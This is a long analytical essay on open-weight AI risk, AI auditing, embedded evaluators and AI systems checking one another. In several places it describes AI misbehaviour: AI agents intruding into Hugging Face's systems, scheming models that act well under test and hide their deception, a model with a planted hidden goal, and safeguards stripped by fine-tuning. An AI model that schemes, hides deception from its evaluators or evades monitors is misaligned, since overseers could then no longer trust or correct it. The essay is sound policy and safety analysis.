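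AISI found that open models lag closed ones in hacking by about as much as Epoch found they do in general. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests are better evidence of how models compare than of what they could do to a well-defended company.

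These figures show the age of the closed models that open models have already matched, which may be a poor guide to when open models will match the newest ones. AISI says that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. It does not claim that open models will match these jumps after the usual delay. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting, and The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking.

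### Whether defenders can act first

Defenders can download an open model too, so a release could make the public safer even if it also helps attackers. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) examined this trade-off in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They thought AI researchers had taken their views on disclosure from computer security without checking that the same reasons applied to AI. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, because a programmer can usually write a fix and send it to users easily. For other kinds of knowledge, they wanted people to ask whether attackers would have obtained it anyway, whether attackers or defenders can make better use of it, whether disclosure will bring more people to work on a solution, and whether an effective solution exists and can spread.

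Seger and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to whole models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They concluded that the risks of openly releasing some models likely to appear soon might outweigh the benefits, and suggested that developers could get many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access.

The general principle is that disclosure helps when defenders can act on it faster than attackers. Suppose that defenders get an ability *h* months before the public does, and need *d* months from then to find a weakness, fix it and get the fix to everyone who needs it. Attackers need *a* months after the release to put the ability to use. The public is then exposed for

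*d* − (*h* + *a*)

months, or not at all if this is negative. For illustration, let *h* be 4 and *a* be half a month. A software company that needs two months has finished in time. A maker of hospital equipment that needs a year leaves its customers exposed for seven and a half months. If the published model had been level with the closed frontier, *h* would be zero, and even the software company's customers would be exposed for a month and a half.

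For cyberattacks, *d* varies widely. Mozilla's paid staff quickly repaired the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, but almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers of other open-source projects had yet to patch most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A lag of four to seven months may be enough for well-staffed organisations, while much of the software they depend on remains exposed. The lag also helps only defenders who can use the closed models during that time or have a maintainer who does so for them.

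### Hugging Face's use of an open model

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. To work out what the agents had done, the company's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff first sent the material to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked it because it contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

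The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days, and the passwords and other credentials in the log never left the company.

This is good evidence that open models have defensive value. The staff could use GLM-5.2 because no outside company could stop them, and it was good enough for the job even though it was months behind the frontier. But attackers can use it just as freely, and it helped the company understand a break-in that had already happened, which is easier than preventing one. Giving vetted investigators a less restricted closed model would have solved the problem of refusals, but they would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company.

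Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to prepare for attacks by having a model ready to run on their own machines.

The intrusion didn't require open weights either. Fortune reports that OpenAI's own models carried it out, including one the company had not yet released. Keeping weights closed evidently doesn't guarantee that a powerful model will do no harm. But the incident doesn't answer the objection that outsiders could misuse open weights, because it involved a company failing to control its own system.

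### The July letter

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of American technology companies urged the US government not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces their campaign to the arrival of Kimi K3, which had nearly matched the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese developers it suspected of copying American models.

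The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has well over a hundred signatories, including NVIDIA, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, SpaceX, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Much of it is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. Many signatories sell chips, computing or services that people use with open models, so they have commercial reasons to support the letter.

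On safety, the signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They offer several arguments for publishing anyway:

- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
- Closed models can also fail or be breached, and outsiders may be unable to detect it.
- If society relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.
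- A broad community can test open models, find their weaknesses and improve their safeguards.

The Hugging Face case supports the first argument, at least for investigators, and the attack itself supports the second. Depending on a few providers is risky, as the third argument holds, but many companies may also build on the same few open models and inherit the same flaws. The last is the many-eyes argument again. Outsiders can develop better safeguards, but they can't make anyone use them. The signatories also appeal to the success of open-source software, but that is mainly evidence about programs as targets of attack.

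### Why Anthropic refused to sign

Some people suspected Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign, of wanting to ban its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a company post that it had ever advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed with the signatories that they widen access and increase competition. He also pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

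He understood the letter to claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He disagreed with both claims and thought the opposite at least as likely. The signatories had hedged more than he suggested, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, but they stated flatly that open models broaden defensive capability.

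Amodei's main example was biology. He worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Vaccines can't be sent out like software updates. A four-month lag would make little difference to a *d* of several years.

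Some biological defences can be ready in advance. Tse and colleagues mention requiring companies that make DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences. These checks would help against people who rely on commercial suppliers, whichever model advised them. But someone has to put them in place before the dangerous model comes out, and publishing the model does not speed that up. On present evidence, the claim that defenders will act first is plausible for well-maintained software but weak for biology.

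Amodei wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He said the tests should be used to determine whether open models pose an additional risk. The rule would be the same for both, but passing would probably be harder for open models. Testers would have to consider how an attacker could modify the weights, whereas the developer of a closed model can rely partly on monitoring.

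Critics see a business motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned that safety rules could amount to regulatory capture by protecting the largest companies from competitors. The Next Web quotes a similar complaint that open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy. The motive may well be real, since Anthropic would benefit if its open competitors had to delay their models. But a business motive doesn't change whether vaccines take longer to develop than viruses. OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, although they too sell mostly closed models.

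### Alexander's neutrality

Scott Alexander argued against open AI in 2015, but he takes neither side in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He originally assumed that an advanced AI would be an algorithm, so anybody who obtained it could become a leading developer. He finds openness less frightening if people can run a finished model but lack the computing power to improve on it.

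Alexander now thinks that open weights add only a limited risk of AI taking over. Closed models are about six months ahead, so if their developers learn to make them safe, those models will have six months to warn people and prepare before open ones catch up. Tse and colleagues likewise left loss of control off their list of risks, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Alexander worries more about criminals. Even so, he would rather wait than use political influence to seek a ban, because he expects governments to react fiercely to the first serious incident.

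For hacking, this means accepting perhaps billions of dollars in damage before anything changes. For biology, he argues that most would-be bioterrorists are incompetent. On Wikipedia's list of attacks by people other than governments, the median number of deaths is zero. AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so he expects a small attack to serve as a warning. He acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before a large one.

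Waiting is also a problem because a ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded. If one of those models could help with something much worse, the warning would have come too late. Alexander's approach is therefore safer for hacking, where the damage will probably grow in steps, than for a biological weapon that spreads by itself.

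His other reason for patience is that open weights are good for freedom, because they are the only way for a person to own an AI instead of using it on terms that a company can change. He also noticed an ambiguity in Anthropic's support for open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so that condition might soon exclude all the best ones.

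### Safeguards that might survive release

If a developer could publish a model's useful abilities without the dangerous ones, much of this dispute would disappear. Most existing safeguards don't achieve this:

| Safeguard | How it works | What happens after release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | The host watches for abuse and cuts off abusers | Protects only the copies that a careful host runs |
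| Guard model | A second model screens requests and answers | Anyone with a private copy can leave it off |
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests | A little fine-tuning can remove it |
| Unlearning | Further training suppresses dangerous knowledge | Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods |
| Data filtering | The developer removes dangerous text before training | Resists fine-tuning much better, but users can supply the missing text |
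| Withheld modules | The developer trains some abilities into separate parts and keeps those parts | Researchers have shown this only on a small scale |

Data filtering has the best evidence. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of technical terms to pick out suspicious documents, then used a classifier (a small model trained to sort text) to check those documents. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

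They then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering had not noticeably reduced their other abilities. This is probably because fine-tuning can easily restore knowledge that safeguards only suppress, whereas a filtered model has to be taught it from the beginning. An attacker therefore has to collect the dangerous material and do much more training.

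A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. Tse and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know which training text produces which abilities. Filtering will probably be less useful against hacking. A developer can leave out specialised virology without making a model worse at programming, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether one wants to fix it or exploit it.

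### Staged release

Developers can also publish in stages, which gives defenders time to prepare. In August 2026, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, chosen security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In the formula above, staged release increases *h*. It also lets a developer stop before publishing the weights, which is irreversible, if the testers find something alarming. But Z.AI helped to write this account and chose the testers, so the account is better evidence that staged release is practical than that staged release made GLM-5.3 safe.

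In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, should publish a yellow one only in stages or to approved users, and should suspend the release of a red one. They recommend putting open models in a more restrictive zone than closed models of the same ability, since the developer can't monitor open models once they are released. Testers should also try to remove an open model's safeguards, because its risk depends on the most dangerous version that someone could make from it.

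The framework also uses marginal risk to set how much testing an open model should get. Testing is most intensive, and includes outside audits, when the model exceeds the closed frontier, standard when it is level, and lighter when it is well behind. This saves effort on harmless models, but it could let a dangerous model through with only light checks if the frontier itself becomes dangerous. Suppose the best closed models become able to help a novice make a biological weapon in January. An open model with the same ability in September would be eight months behind the frontier but just as useful to the novice. The framework's red zone should catch this case because it depends on fixed limits, but only if developers choose to follow the framework, which is voluntary, and apply those limits before they consider the lag.

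*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a more political compromise. The government would relax competition law so that leading American companies could cooperate on security. In exchange, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The companies could keep their newest models closed, which would make the current, unplanned lag between open and closed models deliberate.

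### American policy in late 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for the voluntary review of advanced models before release. On 4 August the White House showed companies its plan for the reviews. The plan left out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, adds that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would be tested, but that the government might later review open models that made a breakthrough.

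The low marginal risk of open models gives some support to this exemption while they are months behind closed ones. But the government would then review models that a company can still withdraw and skip open models, which can't be recalled after release. If it waits for an open model to show a breakthrough in public, people will already have the weights, so it would need to test likely candidates before release.

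The administration has continued to favour open weights. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quotes a White House official on 24 November who described "strong support" as its long-standing policy. The government was also considering tougher action against Chinese models. In the same month, Republicans on the House homeland security committee and the House committee on China published a report on American companies' dependence on Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, highlights the report's recommendation that the United States build up its own open-weight models, and finds the report vague about the specific security risks of the Chinese ones.

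## Review by chosen outsiders instead of the public

A developer can keep the weights private and invite a few outsiders to examine the system. Such confidential review is meant to provide the scrutiny that open-source software gets without releasing anything a criminal could use.

Invited reviewers can sometimes see more than the public would. A person who downloads an open model can't interview the engineers who trained it, read the company's incident reports or find out how its staff use models it hasn't released. Access also affects what reviewers find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which three teams with access to a model's weights and training data discovered a goal that its trainers had planted, while a team without that access did not.

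But confidential review loses much of what made open source attractive, because far fewer people look and they tend to resemble one another. Half a dozen colleagues from one organisation may miss problems that a more varied crowd would catch, as Anderson's remarks on software testers suggest.

Outsiders also can't review a system on their own initiative. Nobody would have chosen Andres Freund, who found the xz backdoor, to audit xz. A company chooses reviewers who are suited to the problems it already expects, or perhaps who are easy to work with.

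The public also loses the ability to check the auditors' work. If a researcher reports a flaw in an open model, anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test. With a confidential audit, the public sees only the conclusions and whatever evidence the company lets the auditors publish, so it has to trust auditors it didn't choose.

### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for making that trust reasonable. It proposes that independent bodies verify leading AI companies' claims about safety and security, and compare the companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

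The outside auditors would audit the whole company instead of a single model. A company might protect its public service well but store the weights carelessly. An auditor who tested only the public service would report that its filters work, but would miss the risk that a thief could take the weights and run the model without those filters. The auditors would also examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, including decisions about models that only its staff use.

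Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", with rough estimates of cost:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
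| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Possibly several million dollars a year |
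| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a model could help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would take the company's word for most other things. At level 2, they would rerun some of the company's own tests and check that it had followed its release procedure.

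Sampling limits what auditors can establish at level 2. If one training log in 200 shows a model deceiving its trainers, auditors who read 100 logs at random have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one such log (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). If the company picks the logs, the chance could be zero.

Level 3 adds compute accounting, in which auditors compare the computing power a company has with the work it says it did. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records leave only 0.1% of that unexplained, the gap is 72,000 chip-hours, about twice what it took to train Open-1B. Auditors could notice a large secret training run this way but not a small one, and stripping the safeguards from an existing model takes much less computing than training one. Level 4 therefore adds tamper-evident records and checks on the chips themselves.

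Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI (systems no more than a year behind the best) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. So the audits possible then could help with faults a developer had overlooked, but could do little about a developer determined to deceive. That is a serious gap if the worry is that a small group will abuse its control of AI.

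An audit also goes out of date quickly, since companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to specify the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. They also think auditors should hold it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. Several of these researchers work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have both experience of auditing and a professional interest in more of it.

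### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditing is the obvious precedent. An accounting firm reads a company's private books and publishes an opinion, which investors use without seeing the books themselves. But the company being audited pays the firm, which may lose the client if it reports too many problems. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. It also barred those firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, though the companies still pay for their own audits.

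*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on these arrangements in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may explain only part of the effect.

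AI auditors have fewer potential clients than accountants do. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any single client, which will be hard when only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. A firm with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves. They add that making payment independent of the findings isn't enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. Even a charity that takes no money from the company can face this pressure. They call for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at level 3 they would require the money to come from a source other than the company.

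### Conditions for credible review

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set five conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write. The company doesn't own them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
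- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disagree openly with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact material only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and only through a time-limited process.
- The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding is secure if it is displeased.
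- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers or other third parties.

Evaluators also have their own rules. Apollo Research does not let staff evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its results.

Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine how a company trained a model. Apollo mainly studies scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model might behave well whenever it recognised a test, so Apollo argues that testing the finished model will not be enough. Reviewers should also look at earlier checkpoints, the behaviour that training rewarded, and what the developer did when warning signs appeared. If a company saw signs of deception and trained the model until they disappeared,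 the finished model might look honest when it had only learned to hide the deception better.

### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with access like an employee's. According to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, Amodei said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" a few days later. On 22 September OpenAI said that outsiders would assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

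The companies were less generous in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators.

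A week later Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access and places only METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so Amodei's promise about editorial control doesn't yet cover everyone who evaluates his company.

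OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research was to send six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Enough to test agreed claims about particular models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
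| Staff | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, with the same exceptions | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but needs confirmation of what employees tell it |

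Anthropic comes closer to meeting the Forum's conditions but doesn't fully meet them. The letter lets companies withhold data that belongs to other people, but a model's architecture belongs to Anthropic and may be relevant to how the model could fail. Anthropic also chose its own reviewer, METR.

Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator, Accenture, is a harder case. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the consulting firm will test Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. Accenture also helps other companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it had announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. That looks like the kind of business relationship the letter would rule out, even if Faculty's testers are excellent.

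Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that this comparison makes the arrangement look weak, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people at an AI company will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also have legal powers and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

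### The dispute over OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's other three assessors have different tasks. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards better answers, and plans a second study of its monitoring systems. Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting the inside of a model, will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour.

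Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reasonably says that this looks a lot like contract work. A contractor who helps a company repair its models may make them safer, but doesn't give the public an independent opinion of the company.

Apollo's agreement is closer to an audit. Its researchers are to assess four claims:

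1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The first three claims are much easier to refute than to confirm. One clear case of sabotage would disprove the third, but to support it, Apollo has to know that it has seen enough of the internal use. With limited access, Apollo may therefore be able to report problems but not to conclude with good reason that there are none.

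The rules about employees could also keep important facts out of Apollo's reports. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish such information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but readers would learn only that some information was missing.

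Critics say that none of this amounts to the access Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, which is likely to deter anyone who wants to report a problem quietly.

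Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the research teams. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own statements support much of this criticism. Transluce said its assessment is not comparable to employee-level access.

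Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Nobody has set binding standards, but the Forum had published its five conditions two months earlier, and Altman's pledge was a fairly clear standard. In its announcement, OpenAI instead linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement companies had signed in late September. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have kept its commitments under the accord while retreating from Altman's stronger one. He still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and he thinks highly of the assessors.

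The disagreement reached Apollo itself in early December, when Alex Meinke, a research leader there, publicly complained that OpenAI was interpreting the evaluation's scope as only one part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

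If Meinke is right, the restriction most weakens Apollo's first claim. A model can acquire a bad incentive at any stage of training, so finding none in one stage would not support a conclusion about training as a whole. Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result. That would be disappointing, but better than a reassuring report based on too little evidence. Meinke's public complaint is mildly encouraging, because it shows that an evaluator can criticise its host while still working there.

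### Auditors and capture

Hibbard warned of regulatory capture in his 2016 reply to Alexander. He was thinking of government regulators, but a small group of private auditors may be even easier to capture, because they depend on the industry for access, information and often their next job. Even without bribes, a few people who work beside a company's staff for months may gradually come to share the company's view of which risks matter, and the public won't be able to tell.

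One answer is to have somebody audit the auditors. David Manheim and colleagues argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that writing audit standards is not enough and can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and nobody follows them. They proposed a permanent board that would develop auditing methods and update them as AI changes. Companies would then find it harder to shop around for an easy standard, and an auditor under pressure could point to rules that neither it nor the company had written. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB that could also take away an auditor's accreditation.

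This makes capture harder, but it doesn't really answer Hibbard, since an industry can influence a board too. For example, the accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the resulting case. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. That would be difficult in a field with so few experts, many of whom have already worked for the leading developers.

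Legislators can give auditors duties that apply whether or not a company invites them in. The version of California's AB 1405 considered in 2025 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits, and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. Registration would help people identify bad auditors, but it wouldn't by itself give good auditors access to a company.

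### Reporting flaws without an invitation

Outsiders can still test a closed model through its ordinary interface without being chosen by a company. Flaw reporting, modeled on coordinated disclosure in software, lets them tell the developer what they find. This partly restores reviewers' ability to select themselves, which is lost in confidential audits.

A case from 2023 shows how it can work. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word forever, eventually printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. They warned that blocking this request would not remove the memorised text from the model, so someone might extract it another way.

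These researchers could follow an established custom because a leak of private data resembles an ordinary security flaw. But someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not know whom to tell, or whether the testing broke the company's terms of service. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three remedies: a standard form for reports, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a centre that passes reports on to other developers. The centre matters because a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, often works on several companies' models, and reporting it to only one leaves the others exposed.

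Only parts of this system exist. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered rewards for some kinds of jailbreak, and OpenAI wants invited assessors to allow time for repairs before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes more sense for a hosted model than for open weights. But in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still asking governments and developers to provide legal protection for good-faith safety research. Even with full protection, outsiders can test only what a company has put on sale, not the models it uses only internally.

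## AI systems as auditors of one another: the idea and its conditions

Human reviewers can examine only a small part of what an AI company's systems do. An AI auditor, meaning an AI system that tests, examines or reports on another, could cover far more. Claim B is true only if people can also rely on the auditor's reports.

### Brin's reciprocal accountability

David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, has long argued for setting AIs against one another. His essay in WIRED, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, runs roughly as follows:

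1. Moral codes have never restrained the worst of the powerful. Clever people find ways round them, and clever AIs will find ways round any rules that developers build into them.
2. Rivalry has restrained the powerful, though imperfectly. Lawyers, companies and scientists expose one another's cheating because they gain by it.
3. AIs will soon act too fast for people to follow, so only other AIs will be able to catch them.
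4. People should therefore reward AIs for exposing one another, for instance with more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources.

Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. His earlier essay, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, adds that the rivals must be independent and about equally capable. He sees two advantages over regulation. Nobody has to define every misdeed in advance, and the watchers will get smarter along with the AIs they watch. IEET's *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights* extends the idea to honest mistakes, arguing that no mind can find all its own delusions.

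Brin (2026) overstates the case in calling rivalry "the only method that ever tamed human predators". Exposure hurt powerful people because voters, customers and courts could act on it, and in an earlier essay Brin gave much of the credit to victims who could confront their abusers. If people can't follow what AIs do, as premise 3 holds, they will have trouble telling a true accusation from a false one. Rewarding an AI with extra computing power for each success will also let it gradually outgrow its rivals, and Brin's proposal depends on them staying roughly equal.

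Rewards and penalties work only if they reach the AI that earned them. A program that can copy itself or change its name can leave a bad record behind, so Brin wants each AI to have a separate, registered identity. Because somebody could fake a registration number, he would tie each identity to a "Soul Kernel", a record in a specific piece of hardware, though most of the AI's work could happen elsewhere. A customer or a rival AI could check the kernel before doing business, as they might check a driving licence. More capable AIs would vouch for lesser ones that had no kernel. People, companies and other AIs could refuse to deal with any AI that failed the check, so Brin doesn't rely on governments for enforcement.

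Registration would make an AI answerable for its actions but not independent of other AIs. A company could register a thousand copies of one model under different names, and they would all have the same weaknesses. Brin also declines to say what court or procedure would decide whether an accusation was true.

### Karnofsky's checks and balances

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who is married to Anthropic's president, describes a more modest arrangement, which he calls "AI checks and balances", in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. A developer trains some AI systems to supervise others. The systems might criticise one another's plans, look for signs of dangerous aims in one another's internal workings, and carry out random audits.

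The auditor would have different incentives from its subject. Training might reward the subject whenever people rate its answer highly, but reward the auditor for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. In Karnofsky's example from computer security, an AI with hidden aims might find a software flaw and save it for later use. An AI that earns rewards only for finding and patching flaws has much less reason to keep one secret. It has even less reason if several such AIs must each find something the others missed, because another may report the flaw first.

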